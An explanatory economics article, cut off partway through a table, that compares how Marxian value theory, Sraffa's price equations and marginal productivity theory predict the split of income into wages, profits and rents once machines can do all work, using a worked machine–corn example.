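# Wages, profits and rents under full labour automation: what the labour theory of value, Sraffa and marginal productivity theory predict

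## What do the three theories explain, and what counts as full automation?

The functional distribution of income is the division of an economy's total income into wages, profits and rents. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the English economist David Ricardo wrote that the principal problem of political economy was to find the laws that govern this division. He later added a chapter on how machinery affects the different classes. Three rival theories have lasted: the labour theory of value, which Karl Marx took furthest; the theory of prices and the surplus that the Italian economist Piero Sraffa published in 1960; and marginal productivity theory, which most economics students now learn first. All three were developed in economies where production needed people. That would no longer be true if artificial intelligence and robots could do nearly all human work,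 and economists who apply the theories to such a world reach different conclusions about who gets the income.

### Wages, profits and rents

Wages are income from work. Profits are income from owning things produced for use in further production, such as tools, buildings or software. The profit rate, written r, is the profit made in a period divided by the value of the capital advanced. An owner who advances machines worth 100 and has 50 left after replacing them earns a profit rate of 50%.

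Rents are income from owning something scarce that competitors cannot reproduce, such as land in Ricardo's theory. A farm with barns and drains fetches more than an otherwise identical farm without them, and people ordinarily call the whole payment rent. Ricardo counted the extra as profit on the capital in the barns and drains, since anyone could build more of them. He counted only the payment for the soil's "original and indestructible powers" as rent. Suppose three grades of land yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (an old measure of volume) from the same labour and capital. While farmers need only the best grade, and there is plenty of it, nobody pays rent. Once they need the second grade as well, owners of the best can charge 10 quarters, because a farmer does equally well paying 10 for the best land or nothing for the second. When the third grade comes into use, rent rises to 20 quarters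 on the best land and 10 on the second.

The labour share is the fraction of total income paid for work. It can fall while wages rise. If income grows from 100 to 150 and the labour share drops from 60% to 50%, total pay still rises from 60 to 75. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that something like this has happened in the United States, and they attribute 16% of real wage growth there between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share itself.

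The division of income into wages, profits and rents does not determine its division among people, called the personal distribution, and one person can receive several kinds of income. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds shares lives partly on profits, and a chief executive's salary counts as wages. In *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2021) build a model in which the labour share falls to zero, but they decline to infer that inequality between people must grow. Incomes could still be equal if everyone owned an equal part of the machines.

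### What each theory starts from

Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, started from hours of work and the wage, which he treated as the goods that workers live on. The labour value of a good is the total labour, direct and indirect, needed to produce it, so a shirt's labour value includes the weaver's hours and part of the hours that went into the loom. When workers spin yarn, they add new value, while the cotton and the spindle only pass on value they already have. Surplus value is the value workers create beyond the value of their wages. If they work eight hours and their wages buy goods that took five hours to make, surplus value is three hours, and all profits and rents come out of it. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, applies the strict version of the theory to artificial general intelligence, arguing that only living labour creates new value and that AI systems, too,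 only pass on the value they already have.

Sraffa started from the methods of production in actual use, described as physical quantities of inputs and outputs, and asked which prices would let every industry replace its inputs and earn the same profit rate. There is one price equation for each good, but the unknowns are the relative prices, the wage and the profit rate, which is one more than the number of equations. Either the wage or the profit rate therefore has to be set from outside, and the other then follows, along with all the prices and the rents of land. Kurz (2012) points out in *Two Critics of Marginalist Theory* that Sraffa needed no demand and supply curves for this and did not assume full employment. Institutions and power fix the outside variable, through what Sraffa called in his notes a "scramble for the surplus". He also remarked that money rates of interest might determine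 the profit rate. Venkatachalam and Zambelli (2020), in *Sraffa, Money and Distribution*, read the remark as an illustration that market forces alone do not settle distribution, and they reject the reading in which a given interest rate completes the theory.

Marginal productivity theory determines wages, profits, rents and prices together, from an economy's supplies of labour, capital and land, the production methods available to firms, and what consumers want. An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed. If ten workers on a farm grow 100 bushels and eleven grow 106, the eleventh worker's marginal product is 6 bushels, and a farmer will hire that worker at any wage below 6 bushels. Competition among employers and among workers pushes the wage to that level. Clark (1908), in *The Distribution of Wealth*, claimed that without friction,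 interest would likewise equal the part of the product traceable to capital. Sraffa and his followers attacked this extension to capital. Kurz notes that "more capital" has a clear meaning where corn, used as seed, is the only capital good. But a stock of looms and lorries can be measured as a single quantity only at given prices, and those prices depend on the profit rate that the quantity of capital was supposed to explain.

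The economist Fabio D'Orlando concludes that the classical approach is better equipped than the marginalist one to analyse an economy without workers, and that Sraffa's equations are a good starting point. He also concludes that economists should drop the labour theory of value because robots can produce without any human contribution. A Marxist would not give up the theory so quickly, since Marx's claim was about value and he never denied that machines produce goods. Working out what happens to that claim when labour hours fall to zero takes some calculation.

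### Three meanings of full automation

People who predict that machines will do all the work may have any of three conditions in mind.

In one sense, full automation means that it is feasible for machines to do every job. Ray and Mookherjee assume that enough robots, working alone, can carry out any task, regardless of cost. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also distinguishes feasible from realised automation. Song treats the feasible share of work as a ceiling that rises with AI capability, and models actual adoption as a separate curve that approaches the ceiling with a lag, so the two can reach the same share at quite different dates.

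Full automation can also mean adoption, where machines do every job because that is cheaper. Ray and Mookherjee mention a burger chain that has not automated. In their view, the technology to replace the staff already exists, but replacing them does not pay at current wages. They also construct a case in which firms hire some people for every task at any wage. Robots can do each task unaided, but a small amount of human help alongside many robots is extremely productive, and the scarcer the help, the more each hour of it adds. Wirkierman, in *Structural dynamics in the era of smart technologies*, separates technical progress, the appearance of a new method, from technological change, its spread through the economy. Whether a machine replaces a worker depends on the wage and the profit rate as well as the technology, because they determine which method costs less.

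The last is self-replication, the production of machines by machines alone. Robots that can do every job in a robot factory may still fail this condition, because they must also produce more robots than they use up. In Ray and Mookherjee's example, robots can do any task, and one robot does ν times the work of a person. Each new robot takes at least half a unit of work to make, where one unit is what a person does, however much other machinery the factory has. If ν is one half or less, making a robot therefore takes the services of at least one robot. No firm ever builds one, and the labour share stays at 50% permanently, even though robots could do every job. If ν is above one half, and some households are patient enough to keep saving, the economy grows without limit and the labour share goes to zero.

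Self-replication is also possible without complete adoption, since machines might mine, smelt and assemble their own replacements while people remain cheaper as waiters. Complete adoption, however, implies self-replication, because building machines is one of the jobs machines would do. Feasibility guarantees neither. Self-replication removes only the need for labour; the machines still need land, ore and electricity, and the owners of those may collect rents. The term full automation best fits feasibility, which means that machines can do every job people do, though whether they do those jobs depends on cost.

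### Most jobs and all jobs

For the labour share, the step from most jobs to all of them can matter more than every step before it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) contains a proof for a simple case. (Moravec's paradox is the observation that physical skills which come easily to people are often harder to automate than reasoning.) Output Y depends on cognitive work X_c and physical work X_p in what economists call the Cobb–Douglas form:

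Y = A × X_c^(1−β) × X_p^β

A is the general level of technology, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to physical work. Suppose machines take over all cognitive work and computing power grows without limit, but they still cannot do one essential physical task. Physical work can then grow no faster than the number of workers, and under competition the labour share settles at β. If β = 0.2, a thousandfold increase in cognitive work multiplies output by about 250, and wages rise by the same factor because workers still receive a fifth of the total. If machines became able to do the remaining task, workers would no longer be assured of that fifth.

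This result depends largely on the Cobb–Douglas form, which fixes the share of income going to each kind of work however their relative prices move. If firms can easily substitute cheap cognitive work for physical work, the labour share falls towards zero even though only people can do the physical work. If firms can hardly substitute at all, the labour share rises, because a growing share of income goes to the physical work that limits production.

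In Ray and Mookherjee's model, the labour share can tend to zero even while people still work in every occupation. Under some conditions, their wages rise without limit, but more slowly than income from capital.

### The machine–corn economy

A small numerical economy lets us compare the theories on the same facts. It produces two goods, machines and corn. A machine wears out completely after one period. Land is free, so there are no rents at the start. Each good has one method that uses people and one that does not.

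| To produce | Method | Machines used up | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 machine | with people | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 bushel of corn | with people | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 machine | without people | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 bushel of corn | without people | 0.3 | 0 |

Before automation only the methods with people are available, and the profit rate is 50% in both industries. Firms pay wages at the end of the period, as Sraffa assumed, so the owner earns profit on the machines advanced and not on the wage bill. Let corn be the unit of account, with a price of 1 per bushel. Write p for the price of a machine in bushels and w for the wage of one worker for one period. The price of each good has to cover the machines used up, 50% profit on them, and wages:

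Machines: p = 1.5 × 0.25p + 0.5w

Corn: 1 = 1.5 × 0.25p + 0.25w

Since 1.5 × 0.25 is 0.375, the machine equation becomes 0.625p = 0.5w, which gives p = 0.8w. Put that into the corn equation:

1 = 0.375 × 0.8w + 0.25w = 0.55w

So w = 1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.82 bushels, and p = 0.8 × 1.82 = 1.45 bushels. If firms instead paid wages at the start of the period and required a 50% return on them as well, as in Marx's calculation of the profit rate, the wage would be 1.21 bushels.

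To calculate the labour share, we can assume the economy produces 120 bushels of corn a period and just enough machines to replace those that wear out. Making the machines takes 10 machines and 20 workers, and growing the corn takes 30 machines and 30 workers, for a total of 40 machines and 50 workers. Wages come to 90.9 bushels. Profits are 50% of the value of the 40 machines, or 29.1 bushels. Wages and profits together account for all 120 bushels, and the labour share is about 76%.

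Now let the methods without people become available. Feasibility holds at once, since both goods have such a method. Self-replication holds as well, because a machine takes only half a machine to make; had it taken more than one, the stock would shrink every period however clever the machines were. Whether firms adopt the new methods depends on cost. At the old prices, and still allowing 50% profit on the machines used:

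Machine without people: 1.5 × 0.5 × 1.45 = 1.09 bushels, against 1.45 with people

Corn without people: 1.5 × 0.3 × 1.45 = 0.65 bushels, against 1 with people

Automation makes machines a quarter cheaper to produce and corn about a third cheaper. The first firm to switch in either industry would earn a profit of more than 50%.

That depends on where the economy started. Suppose the wage had been 1 bushel. The same two price equations then give a profit rate of 140% and a machine price of 1.25 bushels. Growing corn without people would cost 2.4 × 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.9 bushels, which is still cheaper than growing it with them. But building a machine without people would cost 2.4 × 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.5 bushels, more than the 1.25 it costs with them. Firms would automate the farms and go on hiring people to build the machines. The technology is the same in both cases, but labour is cheaper in the second,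 and a method that uses more machines is less attractive when owners expect a 140% return on each one.

The example also shows that automating most of the work can have a very different effect from automating all of it. Suppose the original methods with people needed 99% fewer workers, 0.005 per machine and 0.0025 per bushel, but the same machine inputs. If the profit rate stayed at 50%, the price equations would give the same machine price and a wage of 182 bushels, a hundred times the old one. The labour share would still be 76%. If the last 1% of the work were also automated, there would be no wage bill. The profit rate might not stay at 50% when firms need only one worker where they used to need a hundred. In Sraffa's theory, whether it does depends on forces outside the price equations, whereas a marginal productivity theorist would look to the supplies of workers and machines.

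## Can there be profit without workers in the labour theory of value?

In the labour theory of value, workers create all new value, and profit is part of that value, so an economy without workers should have no profit. Critics answer with a short calculation in which machines make machines and their owners still earn a profit. Marxists have replied in several ways, most of which keep one part of the theory by giving up another.

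### Constant capital, variable capital and surplus value

Marx divided the capital a firm advances into two parts. Constant capital, c, pays for machines and materials, and its value passes unchanged into the product. Variable capital, v, pays wages, and the workers' labour replaces that value and adds surplus value, s. From these Marx formed three ratios: the rate of surplus value, s/v; the organic composition of capital, c/v; and the profit rate, s/(c + v).

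The machine–corn economy before automation shows how the categories work. Let the unit of value be one worker's labour for one period, and write λ for labour value. The inputs of the methods with people then give:

Machine: λm = 0.25λm + 0.5, so λm = 0.67

Corn: λc = 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.25 = 0.42

The wage of 1.82 bushels of corn contains 1.82 × 0.42 = 0.76 units of labour. Each worker adds 1 unit of value and receives 0.76, which leaves 0.24 as surplus value, so the rate of surplus value is 32%.

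The whole economy used 40 machines and 50 workers, so constant capital (c) is 26.7, variable capital (v) is 37.9 and surplus value (s) is 12.1. The organic composition (c/v) is 0.70 and Marx's profit rate is 12.1 ÷ 64.5, or 18.8%. The price equations gave 50%, mainly because they leave wages out of the capital advanced. Dividing surplus value by constant capital alone gives 45%. The remaining difference arises because prices are not proportional to labour values. A machine contains 1.6 times as much labour as a bushel of corn but costs only 1.45 bushels.

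Dividing everything in the profit rate by v gives

r = (s/v) ÷ (c/v + 1)

When firms replace workers with machines, the ratio of constant to variable capital (c/v) rises, and the profit rate falls unless the rate of surplus value (s/v) rises enough to offset this. Marx called this the tendency of the rate of profit to fall. The first firm to mechanise still gains, because it sells at a price that reflects its rivals' higher costs. Once the rivals mechanise too, that gain disappears, and less labour is left to produce surplus value for any of them.

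Marx knew of forces that raise the profit rate. Higher productivity makes workers' food and clothing cheaper, which raises s/v, and makes machines cheaper, which lowers c. Kliman (2007), in *Reclaiming Marx's "Capital"*, reads the law as a prediction of recurrent crises that restore profitability, largely by making machines and materials cheaper, rather than of a long decline. Cheaper food and clothing can raise surplus value only so far, because it cannot exceed the total time worked. If 50 workers become one, surplus value is at most 1, even if that worker earns nothing. So surplus value must go to zero as labour does, and so must the profit rate, provided constant capital does not shrink just as fast.

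### Song's model

Song puts the argument into equations. L is the total amount of work to be done and α is the share of it that AI has taken over, so people still do (1 − α)L. Each unit of their labour creates new value φ and costs a wage w. The capital that existed before AI is c₀, and m is the cost of the AI capital that replaces one unit of labour. Then:

Surplus value: s = (φ − w)(1 − α)L

Variable capital: v = w(1 − α)L

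Constant capital: c = c₀ + mαL

We can see how these behave by using the values of the machine–corn economy (L = 50, φ = 1, w = 0.76, c₀ = 26.7) and assuming that m is 0.5, which makes AI cheaper than a worker.

| Share of work automated | Surplus value | Organic composition | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.1 | 0.70 | 18.8% |
| 50% | 6.1 | 2.1 | 10.4% |
| 90% | 1.2 | 13 | 2.3% |
| 99% | 0.12 | 136 | 0.2% |
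| 100% | 0 | infinite | 0% |

Every replacement saves money for the firm that makes it, but the profit rate falls at each step. Song proves that the rate falls for any positive m, even one far below the wage. As α approaches one, surplus value goes to zero while constant capital approaches c₀ + mL, which is positive, so the profit rate goes to zero.

New kinds of work can delay this by increasing L. In Song's model, human labour shrinks only when the rate of increase in α, divided by (1 − α), exceeds the growth rate of L. As automation advances, L therefore has to grow faster to offset the same yearly increase in α. If AI takes over one more percentage point of all work each year, L has to grow by 2% a year to keep human labour constant when half of all work is automated, and by 10% a year when 90% is.

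The zero result follows from Song's assumption that AI creates no value, so it cannot be evidence for that assumption. In the model, surplus value is a fixed amount per unit of human labour and therefore falls to zero when human labour does.

The limit also depends on machines keeping their value. Song holds c₀ fixed, but in the labour theory a machine is worth the labour needed to produce it, and automating machine production reduces that labour too. If every method needs 99% fewer workers and the profit rate in the price equations stays at 50%, a machine's labour value falls to 0.0067 and a bushel's to 0.0042. The wage is now 182 bushels, which again contains 0.76 units of labour. The rate of surplus value is still 32%, the organic composition is still 0.70, and Marx's profit rate is still 18.8%. With no workers, c, v and s are all zero, and the profit rate is zero divided by zero. Marx's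 formula gives a profit rate of zero only if machines are still valued at the labour they required when people made them.

### Marx on machinery in the *Grundrisse*

Marx himself considered extreme mechanisation in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks from 1857–58 that he never published. He described large-scale industry in which the worker "steps to the side of the production process" and acts as its "watchman and regulator". Wealth then depends less on hours of work than on science and its application. Once this happens, he wrote, labour time "ceases and must cease to be" the measure of wealth, and "production based on exchange value breaks down". He called capital a "moving contradiction" because it drives labour time to a minimum while keeping labour time as the measure of wealth.

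Unlike Song, who forecasts an automated capitalism in which owners earn zero profit, Marx expected the whole system of exchange by labour time to end and people to use the free time for their own development. He did not explain what would set prices afterwards or how the change would come about. Vienneau (2024), in *Is The Labor Theory Of Value Compatible With Automation?*, quotes the passage at length and finds it unclear what part the working class plays in it. He also doubts that such scattered observations add up to a consistent theory.

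### Dmitriev's counterexample

In 1898 the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev imagined an economy in which nobody works and one kind of machine produces, directly or indirectly, all the other machines and every consumer good. Kliman gives a simplified version, in which four machines wear out in producing five. Let p be the price of a machine, the same at the start and the end of the period. The revenue from five machines has to cover the cost of four plus profit on that cost:

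5p = 4p + r × 4p

The price cancels and the profit rate is 25%. It depends only on how many machines come out for each one that goes in.

In the automated machine–corn economy, half a machine makes one machine, so by the same reasoning the profit rate is 100%. A machine then sells for 1.67 bushels. Growing 120 bushels takes 36 machines, and replacing all the machines that wear out takes another 36. These 72 machines are worth 120 bushels and earn 100%, so their owners receive the whole harvest as profit. Yet there is no surplus value, because all labour values are zero. A machine is made with half a machine and no labour, so its labour value must equal half of itself, which is possible only if it is zero. A bushel of corn takes 0.3 of a machine and no labour to grow, so its labour value is zero too.

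The argument returned in the 1980s, when industrial robots were spreading through Japan. In the 1984 article *Robots and Capitalism*, the economic historian Tessa Morris-Suzuki accepted that profit needs surplus value. She argued that manufacturing could be fully automated only if people went on working, and producing surplus value, in the software industry, and that even this would be a temporary respite because software production could be automated too. Steedman's 1985 reply, also called *Robots and Capitalism*, modelled an economy with three industries: software, hardware and a consumer good. At first, software used one unit of labour and the other two industries used none. With wages taking half the net product, surplus value was 0.5 and the profit rate was 13.3%. When Steedman removed the labour and left the other inputs unchanged, surplus value fell to zero and the profit rate rose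 to 31.7%. He concluded that full automation exposes a limit of the labour theory of value, not of capitalism.

Kliman (2001) argues in *Simultaneous valuation vs. the exploitation theory of profit* that to escape this result, a Marxist must deny either that the price of the extra machines and corn counts as profit or that these goods could have a positive price once automation was complete.

### Surplus value from the workers who remain

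Branko Milanovic (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, agrees that automated firms produce almost no surplus value, but explains how they could still be very profitable. He expects automation to increase demand for things that people do better than machines, or that buyers prefer to get from people, such as nursing, coaching, fine cooking and sport. These activities use a lot of labour and few machines, so they generate a great deal of surplus value. However, capital moves between industries until the profit rate is the same in all of them, so prices depart from labour values and each industry's profit is in proportion to its capital. Automated firms own most of the capital, so they collect most of the profit. The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel had held a similar view, which Morris-Suzuki, in *Robots and Capitalism*, summarised as automated enterprises making profits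 only "parasitically".

The machine–corn economy has a case of this. At a wage of 1 bushel, firms automated the farms and went on hiring people to build machines. With the same profit rate in both industries, the price equations are now

Machines: p = (1 + r) × 0.25p + 0.5

Corn: 1 = (1 + r) × 0.3p

The machine price is then 1.33 bushels and the profit rate is 150%. To produce 120 bushels, the farms use 36 machines and no workers, while the machine shops use 12 machines and 24 workers. A bushel now contains 0.2 units of labour, so of each unit of labour a worker supplies, 0.2 goes to wages and 0.8 is surplus value. All 19.2 units of surplus value come from the machine shops, yet the farms own three quarters of the machines in use and receive three quarters of the profit, 72 bushels out of 96. Prices transfer surplus value from the machine shops to the farms, because a machine contains 3.33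 times as much labour as a bushel but sells for only 1.33 bushels.

So Milanovic can explain high profits in firms that employ hardly anyone, which the simple version of the theory seems to rule out. But if the rate of surplus value is constant and automated capital keeps its value, the labour-intensive sector has to double whenever automated capital doubles, or the average profit rate falls. He accepts that the profit rate must tend to zero if AI takes over the whole economy, and argues separately that nobody would be able to buy the output. Dmitriev's case therefore stands. If a higher wage led the machine shops to automate as well, the surplus value available for sharing would drop from 19.2 to zero, but the price equations would still give a profit rate of 100%.

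### Prices that fall during production

Kliman rejects Dmitriev's equation itself. He defends the temporal single-system interpretation of Marx, in which a good's price as an output can differ from its price as an input. Dmitriev, Sraffa and most modern Marxian economists use the same price for both. Kliman illustrates the difference with farmers who invest 10 bushels of corn at $6 each and harvest 12, by which time the price has fallen to $5. They invested $60 and their harvest is worth $60, so they have made no profit, although they have 20% more corn. Valuing both quantities at $5 would give a profit of 20%.

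On this reading, four machines that produce five machines without living labour add no value, so the five together are worth what the four were. The price of a machine falls by a fifth, and the profit rate is zero. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio published a proof that the profit rate cannot fall if real wages do not change and firms adopt only methods that cut their costs. Kliman uses the same reasoning to reject this theorem, arguing that the proof works only because Okishio, too, gave inputs and outputs equal prices.

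In the automated machine–corn economy, one machine makes two, so under the temporal interpretation the price of a machine halves every period. An owner who starts with one machine worth $100 has two worth $50 each after one period and four worth $25 each after two, and so makes no money profit. But the price of corn also halves every period, so a machine still exchanges for 1.67 bushels. Measured in corn, the owner's wealth grows from 1.67 bushels to 3.33 in the first period, a return of 100%. On these numbers, Kliman and Dmitriev agree about who gets the corn but disagree about which unit to measure profit in.

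The unit matters because firms borrow in money. An owner who had borrowed the $100 at any positive interest rate could not repay the loan, and if prices kept halving, many firms would go bankrupt. But the goods each group can buy seem the better measure of how income is divided among workers, owners and landlords, and by that measure owners receive everything.

Kliman's second objection is that Dmitriev assumed machines would have a price. If p is zero, the equation reads 0 = 0 and the profit rate is undefined. Kliman thinks it quite plausible that machines would soon be free, since an automated economy with unlimited natural resources could keep making more of them at no extra cost. That might be true of a world that already had more machines than anyone could use. Until then, making an extra machine uses up half a machine and takes a period, and people who want more than 120 bushels of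 corn will pay for one. If ore or energy limited the number of machines, they would not become free, though some of the income would go to rents.

Kliman mainly aims to show that Marx did not contradict himself, and he says that this does not make Marx's conclusions true. His interpretation keeps surplus labour as the only source of profit, but only by defining profit so that owners can double the goods they command every period and still have a profit rate of zero.

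Fred Moseley, another Marxist economist, keeps input and output prices equal, but in his reading of Marx the hours of surplus labour determine total profit first, and prices then distribute it. In comments on Kliman's *All Value-Form, No Value-Substance* (2016), a series about Moseley's book, he agreed that a fully automated economy could produce a physical surplus. But he held that without surplus labour its profit rate would be zero, so owners would not produce and the economy would not be viable under capitalism. Kliman had objected using the example of an economy that makes 10 units of each of two goods and uses up 4 of one and 8 of the other. If prices do not change during production, the owners have 6 units of the first good and 2 of the second left over, and these are worth something unless both goods are free. Moseley answered in a further comment that such prices would not exist,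 because production would not take place. This seems to assume the point in dispute. Someone who can turn one machine into two has a reason to do so, even if no labour is involved.

### Labour as the cause of changes in profit

Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, defends Marx but concedes a good deal to the critics. He imagines a taxi driver hidden in a box. The company replaces the driver with a robot that drives exactly the same way and costs as much as the driver's wage. Customers notice nothing, and the company's profit stays the same. Wright rejects the usual Marxist answers to this kind of example. He argues that saying value is a relation between people only repeats the theory. Another answer is that workers, unlike machines, can go on strike, but Wright replies that machines break down, and that strikes and breakdowns explain why profit sometimes stops, not where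 it comes from.

Wright's own answer is that Marx's theory explains changes in profit, not its level. He says that humans have "universal causal powers" and machines only particular ones. People can work harder and find better ways of working, whereas a machine repeats what its makers designed it to do. Suppose that demand for restaurant deliveries appears. Human drivers notice and start carrying meals between passengers, while the robots carry on as before, so the company that kept its drivers earns more.

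On this account, labour helps explain how economies grow, but an automated firm can still be profitable, since the robot taxis keep earning the old profit until conditions change. The account also depends on the limits of machines in 2021. Wright allows that later machines might notice new markets too, which would make them "hybrid capital", able to create surplus value for a time before becoming obsolete. Under full automation, machines can do every job people do, including finding new customers and improving methods of production. By Wright's test, such machines would create value, so the theory would no longer predict that profit disappears with the workers.

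### A society that is no longer capitalist

Other Marxists reply that the theory was about capitalism, and that a society without wage labour is not capitalist. Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* takes this view of a world in which self-replicating robots do all the necessary work. In an email discussion among Marxist economists, Levy (2007, *fully automated economy and capitalism*) argued that surplus value is zero when v is zero, unless machines can create it. Levy also argued that we can learn nothing meaningful about capitalism from so abstract a model. Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist who has written widely on the labour theory of value, agreed that this would not be capitalism in the normal sense. But he did not think prices would have to be zero, since firms might still try to maximise profit. If they reinvested all of it, the profit rate would equal the economy's growth rate.

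Levy's position is consistent, and it keeps the theory true by limiting where it applies. But the theory then does not explain who gets the income. People could still own the machines, sell the corn and collect dividends, whatever the system was called.

The reply also does not cover the approach to full automation. An economy that employs 1% of its former workers still has wage labour, so the theory should apply to it. The theory's forecast for such an economy depends on how fast machines lose their value. Song's assumptions give a profit rate close to zero, while cutting workers by 99% in every method leaves the rate at 18.8%.

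Zachariah (2007) argued in the same discussion that if one scarce input constrained production throughout an automated economy, the amount of it in each good would come to regulate prices in place of labour.

### Measuring value in machines

Economists can do this kind of accounting with other inputs even while people still work. Go back to the machine–corn economy before automation and count machines instead of hours. A good's machine content is the number of machines it uses up directly, plus the machines it takes to grow the corn that its workers receive as wages:

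Corn: 0.25 + 0.25 × 1.82 × (machine content of corn), which gives 0.46

Machine: 0.25 + 0.5 × 1.82 × 0.46 = 0.67

(A machine's labour value was also 0.67, by coincidence.) Since it takes 0.67 of a machine to produce a whole one, machines yield a surplus of 50%, just as labour yielded a surplus of 32%. After automation, a machine's machine content is 0.5 and the surplus is 100%. The surplus on machines equals the profit rate both before and after automation, because machines are the only capital that firms advance. Accounting in labour gives no profit rate once there are no workers.

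Okishio proved what became known as the fundamental Marxian theorem: an economy can make profits if and only if workers perform surplus labour. Many Marxists took this as a proof that profit comes from exploitation. The generalised commodity exploitation theorem, which Samuel Bowles, Herbert Gintis and John Roemer developed in the early 1980s, extends the result to other inputs. It calls a good exploited, in a technical rather than moral sense, if producing one unit of it uses up less than one unit, directly and indirectly, with the workers' consumption counted among the inputs. *Exploitation and productiveness* (Veneziani and Yoshihara, 2009) shows that profits are possible if and only if labour is exploited, and equally if and only if any given basic good, such as steel or oil, is exploited. A basic good is one that enters directly or indirectly into the production of every good. The theorem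 can fail for goods that are not basic, such as luxuries that no industry uses.

Tadasu Matsuo tried to restore the distinction between labour and other goods. He argued that the link between profit and surplus labour needs only a technical condition, that the economy can produce more than the materials it uses up, while the link between profit and the exploitation of other goods also depends on what workers consume, which is a social matter. He constructed an economy in which one good is exploited, labour is not, and there is no profit. Veneziani and Yoshihara accept his algebra but object that workers in his example consume more than the economy's net output, so the economy could not reproduce itself, and that some of the goods have negative values.

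In *A Refutation of the Commodity Exploitation Theorem*, Fujimoto and Fujita (2008) argue that the theorem has nothing to do with exploitation. They say it only restates the Hawkins–Simon condition, the mathematical requirement for an economy to be able to produce a surplus of every good, and that discussing exploitation requires prices at which people make unequal exchanges. They may be right, but the same objection applies equally to the fundamental Marxian theorem, which expresses the same productive capacity in hours of labour. In *On the Connection Between Expropriation and Exploitation Part Two*, the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2016) argues that because price equations treat labour just like iron or corn, whatever economists prove about labour they can also prove about iron. If labour differs from other inputs in the real world, the equations have to include that difference, and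 Wolff begins by writing a separate equation for an industry that produces labour. Under full automation, however, there would be no such industry.

Renaud and Cockshott (2016), in *Humans, Robots and Values*, accept that a consistent theory of value could be based on oil, steel or electricity instead of labour. They suggest, for example, that producing a barrel of oil takes perhaps a third of a barrel of oil. They prefer labour because labour content predicts actual prices much better than oil, steel or energy content does. Kliman, though he defends Marx, disputes this evidence and argues that adding up whole industries creates a spurious correlation between prices and labour values. Even if Renaud and Cockshott are right, their finding describes economies in which people work. In the automated machine–corn economy, every good has a labour content of zero, so labour content cannot predict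 relative prices. Machine content is 0.5 for a machine and 0.3 for a bushel of corn, and the ratio of the two equals the relative price of 1.67.

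## What sets profits and wages in Sraffa's theory when machines make machines?

Sraffa's equations give the prices of an automated economy directly, without any need to calculate machine content. They don't determine the split between wages and profits in an economy with workers, but when machines make machines without human labour, they determine the profit rate as well as prices.

### Prices that let each industry replace its inputs

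Sraffa began in the winter of 1927–28 with an economy that produces exactly what it uses up. Kurz (2006), in *The agents of production are the commodities themselves*, gives an example from his notes, which counts the workers' food among the inputs:

| Output | Tools used up | Materials used up | Food used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 tools | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 28 units of materials | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 35 units of food | 10 | 6 | 11 |

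Only one set of relative prices lets every industry buy back what it used. A tool has to exchange for 3 units of materials or 2 units of food. At those prices, the toolmakers keep 2 of their 17 tools and trade 5 for the materials and 10 for the food they need. The calculation does not use hours of labour or consumers' preferences.

If the economy produces more than it uses up, and workers still receive a fixed ration, the equations determine the profit rate and prices together, because the value of an industry's capital depends on prices, and prices include the profit on that capital. Sraffa then allowed workers a share of the surplus, which made the wage a variable and so added an unknown but no equation. Kurz reports that in 1943 Sraffa decided to treat the whole wage as paid out of the finished product instead of advanced at the start of the period.

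That decision also changed which goods are basic. Food is an input to everything if employers advance it to their workers, but not if workers buy it with wages they receive after the harvest. In the machine–corn economy, machines are basic because they are used to make both machines and corn, while corn is not basic because no industry uses it. If we measure the wage in machines, the machine equation alone determines the profit rate, and a better way of growing corn only makes corn cheaper.

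### The wage–profit frontier

The wage–profit frontier gives the highest wage payable at each profit rate with given methods. For the original methods of the machine–corn economy, we can eliminate the machine price from the two price equations and get

w = 4(3 − r) ÷ (5 + r)

where r is a decimal, so that 50% is 0.5. The wage is 2.40 bushels when profits are zero, 1.82 when the profit rate is 50%, and nothing when it is 300%. Carrasco Jiménez (2026), in *Advanced Political Economy*, proves that the frontier slopes downward in any economy of this type: with unchanged methods, a higher profit rate always means a lower wage.

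The maximum profit rate, R, is the profit rate at which the wage is zero. Here it is 300%, because each new machine takes a quarter of a machine to make, so an owner who paid no wages would end up with four machines for every one advanced.

The frontier is a curve when we measure wages in corn, but a straight line when we measure them in machines: the wage is then 1.5 − 0.5r machines. Sraffa showed that an economy with many basic goods has a composite good with the same property, which he called the standard commodity. It is a basket of basic goods that industries could produce using up the same goods in the same proportions. With wages measured in this basket,

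r = R × (1 − wage share)

where the wage share is the part of the basket's net output that goes to workers. At a profit rate of 50% in the machine–corn economy, that share is five sixths.

The equations do not determine where on the frontier an economy will be. Carrasco Jiménez, following the classical economists, takes the wage as given and explains it by workers' bargaining power, which depends on the demand for goods, trade unions, forms of contract, habits and class consciousness. Custom also sets a minimum standard of living below which wages cannot fall. In this view, lower wages do not create jobs, and unemployment affects wages only by weakening workers' bargaining position. Economists who take up Sraffa's remark about money interest instead assume that the interest rate sets the profit rate, which then determines the wage.

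### Automation with some workers left

In the typical case Wirkierman describes, automation reduces the labour needed for production but requires more fixed capital. The maximum wage rises and the maximum profit rate falls, so the old and new frontiers cross. Suppose a new method of making a machine takes 0.4 machines and 0.1 workers instead of 0.25 machines and 0.5 workers, and farms keep their original method.

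| Profit rate | Wage with the old method (bushels) | Wage with the new method (bushels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.40 | 3.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| 100% | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 140% | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 150% | 0.92 | 0 |
| 300% | 0 | not possible |

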